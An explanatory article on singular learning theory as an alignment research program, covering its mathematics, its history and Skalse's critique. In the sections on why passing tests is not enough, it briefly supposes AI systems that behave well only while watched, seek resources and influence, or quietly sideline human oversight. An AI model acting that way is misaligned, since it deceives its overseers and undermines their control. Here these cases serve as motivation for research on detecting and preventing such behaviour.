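# Singular learning theory as an alignment research program and its critics

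## What the theory measures: flat directions, learning coefficients and posterior averages

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators over more than two decades. Since 2023 a group of researchers, most of them at the nonprofit Timaeus and, since June 2026, at its successor Resolution, has tried to turn the theory into tools for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. They hope to infer what a trained network has learned from the geometry around it, to notice important changes during training, and to choose training data that improves the result. Critics reply that the theory leaves out what decides how a network behaves on new inputs, or that its measurements add little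 to a direct test of behavior. The dispute concerns a small set of mathematical quantities, most of which take only calculus and some probability to understand.

### Loss landscapes and flat directions

A neural network computes an output from its input and its parameters, or weights, which form a long list w of d numbers. The loss measures how badly the network predicts. It is usually the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. The average over a training set of n examples is the empirical loss Lₙ(w), and the average over the entire distribution the examples come from is the population loss L(w). SLT is mainly about the geometry of L. The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each w is a location and the loss is the height there, with d horizontal directions instead of two. Training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves w downhill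 in small steps, each computed from a few examples.

In linear regression, the loss landscape is normally a bowl with one lowest point. Statisticians call such a model regular, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions for regularity. Different parameters must always give different probability distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the predictions change when the parameters move a tiny distance, must be positive definite, meaning that every small move changes the predictions. A model that fails either condition is singular. Many textbook theorems assume regularity, including the theorem that the posterior distribution over the parameters approaches a Gaussian around the best value as data accumulate.

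Neural networks fail both conditions. A ReLU unit passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so doubling all the weights going into the unit and halving all the weights coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Interviewed by Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who leads much of the alignment work on SLT, treated this scaling symmetry as enough to prove that networks are singular but rather boring in itself, since it exists whatever the network has learned. Other flat directions depend on the solution. For instance, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without effect. Degeneracy means the presence of directions along which the loss barely changes, and Murfet argued that solutions which work in different ways have different kinds and amounts of it.

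Two parameter settings can also have equal loss without computing the same function, because the training data may not single out one function. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, call this underspecification and make it central to their argument about alignment. They argue that networks that do equally well in training can reach their answers differently and then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give a small example in which a network must classify strings of brackets. One algorithm checks that the brackets nest properly, while another checks only that there are as many opening as closing brackets. Both classify every training example correctly. Since the two solutions have the same loss, any preference for one over the other must have another source, which SLT locates in the shape of the loss landscape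 around each solution.

### The local learning coefficient

To measure that shape, take a local minimum w₀ and a small ball around it in which no point has lower loss. Choose a tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of those parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and the speed at which it shrinks is the thing of interest. Lau and colleagues adapt a theorem of Watanabe's, by which, for small ε,

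V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and m is a positive integer called the multiplicity, which contributes at most logarithmic factors. When m = 1, as is common, the volume shrinks like ε to the power λ.

In a model with one parameter w and loss w², the excess loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens the interval from 0.2 to 0.02, so a hundredfold drop in tolerance reduces the volume tenfold. If the loss is w⁴, the minimum is flatter and the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The same drop in tolerance then shortens the interval from about 0.63 to 0.2, a factor of only 3.2. A perfectly flat direction loses no volume and adds nothing to λ. A lower coefficient therefore means more volume near the minimum at small tolerances, and so more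 degeneracy.

In the interview, Murfet's example with more parameters was a loss that is a sum of squares. Ten squares give λ = 10/2 = 5. If there are ten parameters but only eight appear in the sum, two directions are free and λ = 8/2 = 4. A regular model with d parameters always has λ = d/2, so people often describe the LLC as half of an effective number of parameters. In a singular model, λ can be far below d/2 and need not be a multiple of one half. The forum post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* bounds λ using r, the rank of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which is roughly the number of directions with real curvature. The lower bound, r/2, is a known result, and the post offers its own proof of the upper bound, r/2 + (d − r)/4. The 1/4 is the learning coefficient of w⁴, and it appears because a direction without second-order curvature at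 a minimum is at least as flat as a fourth power.

The logarithms in the formula come from places where valleys cross. A commenter on the forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* gave the example of a network that multiplies its input by θ₁θ₂, with loss θ₁²θ₂². The loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the minima form a cross. Along the arms, away from the center, the loss behaves like the square of a single parameter, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. At the crossing, within the square from −1 to 1 on each axis, the area with loss below ε is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The exponent is still 1/2, but m = 2, and the extra logarithm means that there is somewhat more low-loss area around the center than around a point on an arm. Raising one of the powers lowers λ itself, as in Lau and colleagues' example w₁²w₂⁴, which has λ = 1/4 at the origin.

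The learning coefficient λ can also be interpreted in terms of information. Halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying where in the ball a parameter of the required quality lies takes λ more bits. For a solution with an LLC of 1,000, each halving of an already small error takes 1,000 more bits. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates alters the constant c but not λ. Older measures of flatness based on the Hessian can change when a ReLU unit is rescaled, even if the network still computes the same function.

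When SLT researchers call a solution with a low LLC "simple", they mean simple for a particular model to implement on particular data. Lau and colleagues constructed a one-parameter example to show that such a solution need not be simple to describe. Let f₁ be a plain function such as the identity, let f₂ be a random lookup table, and let the model output w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂. Near w = 0 the eighth power makes the output almost insensitive to w, and with squared error the lookup table gets λ = 1/16. The identity function, at w = 1, gets λ = 1/2. The lookup table is therefore simpler by the LLC, even though the identity function has a shorter description. Lau and colleagues add that the example feels contrived, because the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a parameter that blends two ready-made programs.

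### Prior, posterior and free energy

Volume matters in Bayesian statistics because a Bayesian does not pick one setting of the parameters. The starting point is a prior π(w), a probability distribution over parameters before any data arrive; for a network one can think of the random distribution from which its initial weights come. After n examples the prior turns into the posterior, which is proportional to

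exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) · π(w).

Parameters that predict the data badly lose posterior weight exponentially fast as the number of samples, n, grows. In this setting, "learning" means this change in the posterior and involves no gradient steps.

The share of the posterior that a region U holds is proportional to the integral of this expression over U, written Zₙ(U). Minus its logarithm, Fₙ(U) = −log Zₙ(U), is the free energy of the region, a name borrowed from physics. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight. Watanabe's central result, in the local form that Lau and colleagues use, is that for a region around a minimum w₀ and for large n

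Fₙ(U) ≈ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n,

with a correction of −(m − 1)·log log n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

A rough argument shows where the logarithm comes from. The exponential factor becomes small once the loss exceeds its minimum by much more than 1/n, so Zₙ(U) is about exp(−n·Lₙ(w₀)) times the volume V(1/n), which shrinks like n to the power −λ. Taking minus the logarithm of this product gives approximately n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and is the total loss over all n examples at the bottom of the valley. The second penalizes narrowness, because the tolerance 1/n tightens as n grows, and a valley with a higher λ loses volume within that tolerance faster.

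In a regular model, the complexity term is (d/2)·log n at every minimum, so it cannot distinguish between two solutions of the same model. The classical formula distinguishes them by a further term, half the logarithm of the determinant of the Hessian. For a network with flat directions, that determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, whereas the SLT formula stays finite. Lau and colleagues recount that earlier attempts to explain a preference for wide minima ran into this problem with the determinant.

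If two valleys have equal loss, the n-terms cancel and the valley with the lower LLC gets more posterior weight, by a factor of about n raised to the difference in λ. Watanabe calls this internal model selection. If the simpler valley has the higher loss, the outcome depends on n. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues show that the simpler, less accurate solution dominates as long as n/log n is smaller than the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss. For example, if its loss is 0.001 higher and its λ is 10 lower, it holds most of the posterior until n reaches roughly 117,000, ignoring the smaller terms. After that, the weight shifts to the more accurate and more complex solution. SLT researchers call such a shift a phase transition. They often look for its counterpart during ordinary training, which assumes that SGD finds the solutions with the most posterior weight. Wang and Murfet describe that link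 as a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

### Estimating the coefficient

Exact values of λ are available for only a few families of models, so for a real network one has to estimate it. Lau and colleagues do this by asking how much the loss rises, on average, when the parameters wander near the trained ones. Their estimator is

λ̂ = nβ · ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀) ).

The average E is taken over a modified posterior, proportional to exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖²). At an inverse temperature of β = 1, the data have their usual influence, and smaller values weaken it so that the parameters range more widely. The γ term replaces the prior with a Gaussian centered on w₀, which keeps the average local to one trained network. Researchers approximate E with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at w₀ and takes gradient steps with random noise added. The accuracy of SGLD on large networks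 is disputed.

The one-parameter examples show why such a formula gives the right number. If we ignore the γ term and the loss is w², the modified posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is then also 1/(2nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near its minimum and so rises less for a given small change in w, the same calculation gives 1/4.

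Rearranging the formula gives an average n·Lₙ(w) of about n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ/β. The original recipe sets β = 1/log n because this makes the expression equal to the two leading terms of the free energy, n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n. Watanabe had found this in 2013 for the model as a whole, as a way to estimate free energy from a single set of samples.

### How posterior averages respond to the data

The LLC describes one valley with one number. Much of the program's recent work uses a different result, which describes how the posterior shifts when the data change a little. Let g(w) be any measurement one can make on a network, such as its loss on some test question, and write ⟨g⟩ for its average over the posterior at inverse temperature β. Add to the loss a small multiple h of some other function M, so that L becomes L + hM. Every parameter's weight in the posterior then picks up a factor exp(−nβhM(w)), which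 for small h is close to 1 − nβhM(w). The weights must still sum to one, so the new average is

⟨g⟩ₕ ≈ ( ⟨g⟩ − nβh⟨gM⟩ ) / ( 1 − nβh⟨M⟩ ) ≈ ⟨g⟩ − nβh · ( ⟨gM⟩ − ⟨g⟩⟨M⟩ ).

The last bracket is the covariance of g and M under the original posterior, which measures whether the two tend to be high at the same parameters. The rate of change is therefore

d⟨g⟩/dh = −nβ · Cov(g, M) at h = 0.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, prove this identity by differentiating the integrals; physicists have long known it as a fluctuation–response relation. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, picture the posterior as a cloud of sampled parameters. The perturbation shifts weight from samples where M is above average to samples where M is below average. The average of g therefore falls if g tends to be high where M is high, and stays the same if the two are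 unrelated.

One can check the identity by hand when L = w², M = (w − 1)² and the measured quantity is w itself. The posterior is a Gaussian around zero with variance 1/(2nβ), and the covariance of w with (w − 1)² is −1/(nβ), so the identity predicts that the average of w rises at rate 1 as h increases from 0. A direct calculation agrees, since the minimum of w² + h(w − 1)² is at h/(1 + h), which also rises at rate 1 at h = 0.

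The identity is attractive because its right-hand side refers only to the original posterior. One can sample around a single trained network, record the losses, and use them to compute the first-order effect of any number of changes to the data, without retraining for each one. If the change mixes a little of another data distribution into the training distribution, M is the loss on the other distribution minus the loss on the original one. If the change gives extra weight to one example, M is that example's loss minus the average loss.

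Three tools use this. Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities. A susceptibility is the response of ⟨g⟩ to a shift in the data, divided by nβ so that it equals −Cov(g, M). The term comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is the response of a material's magnetization to an outside field. Baker and colleagues choose a g for one component of a network, such as an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. This g is the rise in loss when only that component's weights vary and all other weights stay at their trained values. Its average is closely related to an LLC restricted to the component, so the susceptibility is something like the rate at which the component's LLC changes with the data. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) and the work of Wang and colleagues use a simpler g, the loss on a chosen dataset.

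Influence functions measure how much a single training example affects a trained model. The classical formula multiplies the gradient of the measurement g by the inverse of the Hessian and then by the gradient of the example's loss. The Hessian has no inverse when there are flat directions. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the formula with the Bayesian influence function (BIF), −Cov(ℓᵢ, g), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and the covariance is taken over parameters sampled near the trained ones. The BIF has no factor of nβ because they define influence using the sum of the losses over the examples, not the average. They show that for regular models its leading term is the classical formula, so the two versions differ only where the landscape is not a simple bowl.

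Patterning reverses this calculation. The susceptibilities form a matrix χ, with a row for each measurement and a column for each possible change to the data. A small change dh in the data shifts the measurements by dμ = χ·dh, up to the constant nβ. Wang and Murfet choose a desired shift dμ and solve for the smallest dh that produces it, using the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. Some shifts cannot be produced, because no combination of the available data changes moves the measurements in that direction. When a solution exists, it is a list of training examples to weight up or down before training again.

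### What the results assume

All of these quantities describe a Bayesian posterior, while a trained network is a single point found by SGD. The free energy formula also applies only when the sample size n is large. As Murfet told Filan, nobody knows the lower-order terms for a network of practical interest, and at a given sample size they could in principle outweigh the terms the theory supplies.

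The results about volume and free energy require the loss to be analytic, which is stronger than smooth and means that the loss equals its own Taylor series near every point. They also require a bounded parameter space and a condition called relatively finite variance, which requires, among other things, that all the best parameters give the same predictions. Lau and colleagues note that this condition holds automatically when the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but that it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data. The local version requires w₀ to be a minimum of the population loss and at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby. The estimator also assumes that a Gaussian pull toward w₀ gives the same coefficient as a ball with a sharp edge, which Lau and colleagues state as a conjecture.

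The response identity holds at any n and needs no theorem about singularities. It requires only that the posterior's averages exist and vary smoothly with h. But it is exact only for infinitesimal changes in the data. It is also about the posterior built from the population loss, which nobody can compute, so researchers use one built from a finite dataset instead.

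## The case for the program: alignment works through data, and data works through structure

An argument about training data connects this mathematics to alignment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues gave the fullest version of it in their February 2025 position paper. They begin with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we want. In deep learning, developers don't put a purpose in directly. They choose data and a training procedure, training adjusts the weights, and they find out how the resulting model behaves only afterward.

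### Alignment methods as choices of data

Most current alignment methods change what a network trains on. In instruction tuning, developers train the network further on tasks paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Constitutional AI replaces many of those human judgments with a model's judgments, guided by written principles.

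In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025), Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, pointed out that developers use the same procedures to align models and to make them more capable. Next-token prediction is called pretraining when the data is internet text and instruction tuning when the data is examples of helpful answers. Reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model when the reward comes from an automatic checker of mathematics or code, and it is called RLHF when the reward comes from human preferences. When a listener asked why data should matter more than architecture or computing power, Hoogland answered that one architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often arrive at very similar internal representations.

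This describes fine-tuning well. It fits reinforcement learning more loosely, because there the network's actions help produce its training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues count RLHF as a change to the "effective" data distribution, but they say the feedback loop is a further problem for their approach, and that solving it will require statistics for non-independent samples. The looser fit matters because they expected reinforcement learning to play a much larger part in training future models.

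### From data to behavior, link by link

The program's central claim is that four kinds of structure correspond to one another: patterns in the training data, the geometry of the loss landscape, the course of training, and the algorithms inside the finished network. Its researchers call this the S4 correspondence. Data and architecture determine the landscape. The landscape and the optimizer determine the path of training, which ends at particular weights. Those weights implement the algorithms that control how the network responds to inputs it has never seen.

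In a weak sense, this is nearly true by definition, because different data give a different loss, training descends that loss, and the resulting weights fix the network's outputs. The program depends on a stronger claim, that researchers can describe each stage compactly and that a recognizable pattern at one stage goes with a recognizable pattern at the next. The evidence for this is much stronger between some stages than others.

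The link from data to the order of learning has the strongest support. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Saxe and colleagues on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units. These networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and most robustly. Small language models also learn in stages, starting with pairs of adjacent words, then longer phrases, and then induction, which means continuing a sequence as it continued earlier in the same text. The forum post *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that researchers could find such stages by probing the local geometry of the loss, using a method that does not depend on the particular model or dataset.

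SLT's theorems don't establish the link from landscape to training, because they cover the posterior but not SGD. As evidence that SGD behaves similarly, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a study by Carroll and colleagues. The study trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to solve linear regression problems given in the prompt. In some training runs, the network first approached a method that works on any such problem, then moved to one that relies on memorized training problems. The second solution had the higher estimated LLC, which matches the order the theory gives for a posterior as data grows. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one small, artificial task.

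The last link, from internal structure to behavior in new situations, matters most for alignment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say openly that they are stating a position on this link. They write that the connection between such structure and generalization "remains to be mathematically clarified", even though researchers have found that many networks contain circuits, small groups of components that jointly carry out a task.

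### Why passing tests is not enough

Suppose two networks behave identically on every example in training and testing. One tries to do what its developers want. The other behaves well because it is being watched, and will stop once it is in use. Alignment researchers call the second case deceptive alignment, and Hoogland treats telling the two networks apart as the minimum that interpretability should achieve. More tests would narrow the possibilities, but no finite set can settle what a network will do on every untested input. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) compares the situation to program verification, where checking inputs and outputs is generally not enough to show that software does what its programmers think it does.

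That argument is purely logical and leaves open how often training produces the bad network. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think the danger is real even if the training data give aligned behavior alone the lowest possible loss. Human values are full of exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule of thumb that satisfies most training examples may need fewer effective parameters. With limited data, the posterior can favor that rule. Developers also prune networks and store their weights at lower precision to run them on phones or robots, which again trades accuracy for simplicity.

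Even accurate data may contain patterns that nobody wants a model to act on. For instance, resources and influence help with almost any goal, so a model might learn to seek them. In Murfet's "Queen's dilemma", a superhuman system has learned how poor human decisions are compared with its own. It might sideline people without openly contradicting them, so that human oversight continues only formally. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also cite experiments in which further training easily undid safety fine-tuning. They infer that the fine-tuning had created only shallow structures, which may break in unfamiliar situations even though the model's capabilities survive.

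The weak point of the shortcut argument is its assumption that the aligned solution is more complex than the unsafe one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider this reasonable to expect but do not measure it. In the regression study they cite as support, the simple solution generalized while the complex one memorized, so a preference for simplicity helped, at least by the usual standards of machine learning. Whether that preference helps or hurts alignment depends on which solution has the lower LLC, and nobody has measured that for anything as complicated as human values.

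### Learning to read and learning to write

If the two networks cannot be distinguished by their behavior on tests, the program proposes to look at their structure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues divide the work into "learning to read" and "learning to write".

Reading here means interpretability. It rests on the hypothesis, which the program's researchers call structural Bayesianism, that the loss landscape around a set of weights reflects the algorithms those weights implement. If so, one might be able to infer the algorithms from measurements of the landscape. In the talk, Hoogland compares this to striking a piece of metal with a hammer and listening to the vibration, which carries information about the metal's crystal structure. Susceptibilities apply this idea to networks, with a small change in the data in place of the hammer blow.

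Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hope that writing, or patterning, will gradually take developers from programming a model indirectly to programming it directly. Hoogland compares this to condensed matter physics, where researchers can sometimes start from the optical or magnetic properties they want and derive a recipe for a material that has them.

Both aims require a causal chain from data to behavior that people can at least partly work backward through, which is difficult because many different causes can have the same effect. In *SLT for AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) therefore calls both structural Bayesianism and the S4 correspondence hypotheses. He adds that success would not guarantee safety, and that fundamental progress may be necessary if the field is not on track to solve alignment by default. This conditional claim is easier to defend than the position paper's thesis that understanding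 is necessary.

### Steam engines, and two objections

The obvious objection is that developers have come this far without much theory and could continue the same way. Machine learning advanced by trial and error, and fine-tuning and RLHF turn text predictors into useful assistants surprisingly well, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues grant.

They answer with the history of the steam engine. Engineers developed it by tinkering, and raised pressures and temperatures because that gave more work for the same fuel. Hoogland recounts that in 1817 a steamboat boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people, and the House of Commons set up a select committee. The committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. It also wanted research into how engines behaved as pressures rose. Thermodynamics followed some decades later. Hoogland likens safety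 valves to the guardrails on today's models and pressure tests to evaluations for dangerous capabilities. He extends the comparison to the mathematics, where SLT adds degeneracy to loss as thermodynamics added entropy to energy.

In this account, though, the practical rules came first, and people ran steam engines under them for decades before the theory arrived. The story supports the view that theory becomes valuable as engineers push a technology to extremes, but it is weaker evidence that safety has to wait for theory. The position paper's other example, nuclear power, is stronger evidence for that claim, since it is hard to imagine anyone running a reactor safely without nuclear physics. Advanced AI may be more like a reactor than a boiler, especially if nobody can learn from the first serious accident. But neither example is a reason to think SLT in particular will be the theory that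 helps.

Other critics hold that nobody will ever understand large networks well enough, and that researchers should work on guardrails and policy instead. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond by pointing to the success of sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features people can often recognize. They also suggest that larger networks might be easier to interpret, because more capacity may let them converge on simpler, shared structure. And they quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that physicists could test a theory of the inside of a star against observation, even though it seems less accessible than anything else in the universe. But they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. The autoencoder results also came from mechanistic interpretability, not SLT. They are evidence that networks contain structure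 people can interpret, but they don't establish whether studying the loss landscape is a good way to find it.

### How the goals changed

The program began a year and a half before this argument about data. In July 2023, Hoogland and colleagues proposed to understand networks through phase transitions, the moments in training when new structure forms. They conjectured that most of what deep learning researchers called phase transitions were the kind of shifts SLT describes for the posterior. Under their proposal, tools from the theory would detect a transition, locate the weights involved, and help evaluators decide when and where to look. In the ideal case, developers could prevent a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness from forming, or abort the training run. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented that they were underselling the idea. He argued that anyone watching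 a network can extrapolate while it changes slowly, so safety problems become hard exactly when changes are sudden.

The founding post listed ways the program could fail. Too few important structures might form in transitions, or there might be too many transitions to sort. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the structures might be so isolated from one another that understanding them would not explain the model as a whole. When Timaeus launched in October 2023, it said the strongest criticism it knew of was the uncertainty about how common transitions are. A skeptic commenting on the announcement asked whether anyone had established real phase transitions, as opposed to S-shaped loss curves, outside toy models. One of the program's researchers replied that this was not yet established for Bayesian phase transitions, but that one could be reasonably confident they exist.

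The founders had allowed six months for a first check and roughly met that deadline. In February 2024, Timaeus (2024) reported distinct stages in a language model with 3 million parameters and a regression model with 50,000. But the changes were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, so the researchers began to speak of "developmental stages" instead of "phase transitions". The new name fits the evidence better, but gradual change weakens the original case for safety, because Wentworth's observer has time to see it coming if they are measuring the right thing. The remaining argument was that some stages do not show up in the loss, so people who watch only the loss would miss them. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, later reviewed the 2023 post favorably but doubted that phase transitions should be its central object. She would have focused on explaining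 generalization, and the program has since moved in that direction.

A second early promise was "understanding-based evals", evaluations that consider how a model reaches its answers. In a late 2024 interview with Filan, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland hoped to learn when a benchmark score predicts behavior in deployment, and someday to detect that a model is planning to turn on its developers. A more modest project, "singular psychometrics", aimed to distinguish scores due to memorization from scores due to generalization. Timaeus's partner was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Timaeus told its funders it would finish the project by the end of March 2025. Neither *SLT for AI Safety*, from July 2025, nor the 2026 statement that launched Resolution mentions the project, so it seems to have lapsed as a stated goal. A companion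 project, on how far a model's weights can be compressed and what this implies for weight theft, was due by April 2025. Timaeus listed a paper on compressibility and SLT that October.

The record on scale is also mixed. In early 2024 the aim was to analyze GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by the end of the year. Timaeus (2025) reported that it could estimate LLCs for models with billions of parameters, but the report's studies of developmental stages all used small models. It also promised work on models with tens of billions of parameters, new circuit-finding methods within the year, and concrete safety improvements for frontier models within six to twelve months. The circuit methods arrived in part, with Hoogland's 2025 talk describing how susceptibilities separate the attention heads involved in induction from the rest. The frontier improvements did not arrive on time. In 2026 Resolution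 still described the program's applications as at "billion-parameter scale", and it wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier.

Work on shaping models through their training data began sooner than planned. The February 2025 report had expected better ways of choosing training data to be two or more years away. In his talk later that year, Hoogland said that the group had mostly studied learning without trying to steer it, but he also described a simple experiment in which a colleague altered the training data to try to remove one feature from a model, much as a biologist knocks out a gene. By December Timaeus was presenting "initial work" on using training data to control what a model learns, and Wang and Murfet's paper on patterning followed in 2026.

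The ambitions for the theory have narrowed. Resolution, which brings the Timaeus researchers together with others from the AI Security Institute, treats SLT as one of several approaches, any of which could fail. Its founders write that the theory "cannot itself provide the full picture". It might show when intervening in training would influence a model most, but not which intervention to make, because that depends on what the model should do. To decide that, they look to scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check.

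## The first criticism: the theory leaves out what decides how networks generalize

A month after Timaeus launched, Joar Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that SLT cannot explain why neural networks generalize, or do well on examples outside their training set. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of handwritten digits and then classify new digits correctly. If we randomly label the test images and add them to the training set, the network can often fit all the images. Some settings of its parameters therefore get every training image right and most test images wrong, but ordinary training rarely finds them. The network must have an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some solutions that fit the data rather than others.

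Skalse says that in a Bayesian learner, this bias comes from the prior over parameters and the parameter-function map, the rule that assigns each setting of the weights a function from inputs to outputs. Together they determine how probable each function is before any data arrive. Skalse objects that SLT abstracts away from both. Its theorems hold for almost any prior and any analytic map, so they apply equally to learners that generalize well and those that generalize badly.

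In the free energy formula, the prior affects only the bounded remainder, while the term λ·log n keeps growing with the number of examples n, so the prior matters less and less. Suppose one valley starts with 1,000 times the prior weight of another that has the same loss and an LLC lower by 1. Their posterior weights are equal at about n = 1,000, and beyond that the second valley has more. Skalse is concerned with what happens before that point, because classical learning theory already guarantees that a well-behaved learner generalizes once it has enough data for the number of functions it can express. Generalization is therefore puzzling only while data are scarce.

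Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the learning coefficient λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map, and that Watanabe had used it to prove a result about generalization, namely that the expected error of Bayesian predictions approaches zero like λ/n. He is right that Skalse's phrase "abstracts away" is too strong. But SLT has no general result about which functions get a low λ under a neural network's map, and this weaker criticism is enough to support Skalse's conclusion.

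### The polynomial example

To show that a low learning coefficient need not go with a simple function, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* describes a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The training set is one data point, with input 1 and output 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it exactly, and most people would guess the constant. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because its parameters can be changed in more directions without changing the function. For instance, when all five factors of the constant term are zero, changing any one of them leaves the term at zero. The learner would then tend to learn x⁴, the most complicated of the five functions.

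The calculation does not support this. At x = 1 the model's output is the sum S of its five coefficients, so the loss is (S − 1)², up to a constant factor. Since S is θ₁ plus terms that do not involve θ₁, S can replace θ₁ as a coordinate. The loss is then the square of one coordinate and does not depend on the other 14. Every exact fit, including x⁴ and the constant, therefore has λ = 1/2.

The claim would still fail with more data. With five or more different inputs, the data determine all five coefficients, and the loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors. Each squared error contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ is 5/2 whichever of the five functions is the true one. Only the multiplicity differs. It is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, but it enters the free energy through log log n, which grows extremely slowly.

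Skalse's broader point still holds, and the corrected example may support it better. If the prior draws each parameter from a standard normal distribution, a product of five parameters lies within 0.1 of zero about 60% of the time, compared with 8% for a single parameter. A learner that has seen only the point (1, 1) will therefore usually give the constant term almost no weight and make up the sum from higher powers of x. This strong bias toward the less plausible functions comes entirely from the prior and the map from parameters to functions. λ does not measure this bias because it is the same for every fit. A real reversal is also possible, as with the random lookup table of Lau and colleagues.

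Several people in the discussion called the polynomial model pathological, and Skalse agreed. One commenter explained how neural networks differ. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. When two neighboring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along the combined piece without changing the function, so the simpler function has a flat direction that the more complicated one lacks. Skalse accepted that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but objected that SLT's theorems do not establish this.

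### Murfet's reply and what each side conceded

Daniel Murfet first replied, in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, that Skalse had compared two different kinds of complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a function, and up to a constant it does not depend on the learner. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how hard it is to refine a parameter that is already almost right. One can build a model in which refining a solution near the zero function is hard and refining one near x² is easy. Murfet did not consider this a problem, because λ describes the search within a given model.

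Skalse answered that this was exactly his point. If λ measures how much information it takes to refine a solution, a low λ does not by itself imply that the solution will generalize. Murfet then separated two questions that people often conflate. One is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all, when older criteria such as the Bayesian information criterion penalize every parameter. The other is why neural networks, among all such models, do generalize on the data people care about.

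Murfet thought that SLT came close to answering whether such models can generalize, since a singular model can have a λ far below half its parameter count. Open questions included whether the large-n formulas apply in practice and whether SGD resembles the posterior. He conceded that SLT was far from explaining why neural networks in particular succeed. Its results specific to networks covered tanh networks, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks. Nobody could say what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural".

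He did claim that SLT narrows the problem. For a parameter drawn at random from the posterior, Watanabe's theory gives an expected loss on new data of about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss at the bottom of the valley and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the losses on individual examples vary across the posterior. If λ + ν is 1,000 and n is a million, the second term is 0.001. To explain why networks generalize, one would have to explain why L₀, λ and ν are low for networks on natural data. Murfet said that he did not know much about why they would be.

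Skalse called this reduction relevant and non-trivial. He also expected SLT to help with phase changes in training and thought it might give a good account of grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. But he did not find it mysterious that large models can generalize at all, because an ideal Bayesian would give some prior probability to every computable model. On the question about neural networks, he said he could not have described his own criticism better than Murfet had, and later edited his post to point readers to Murfet's comment.

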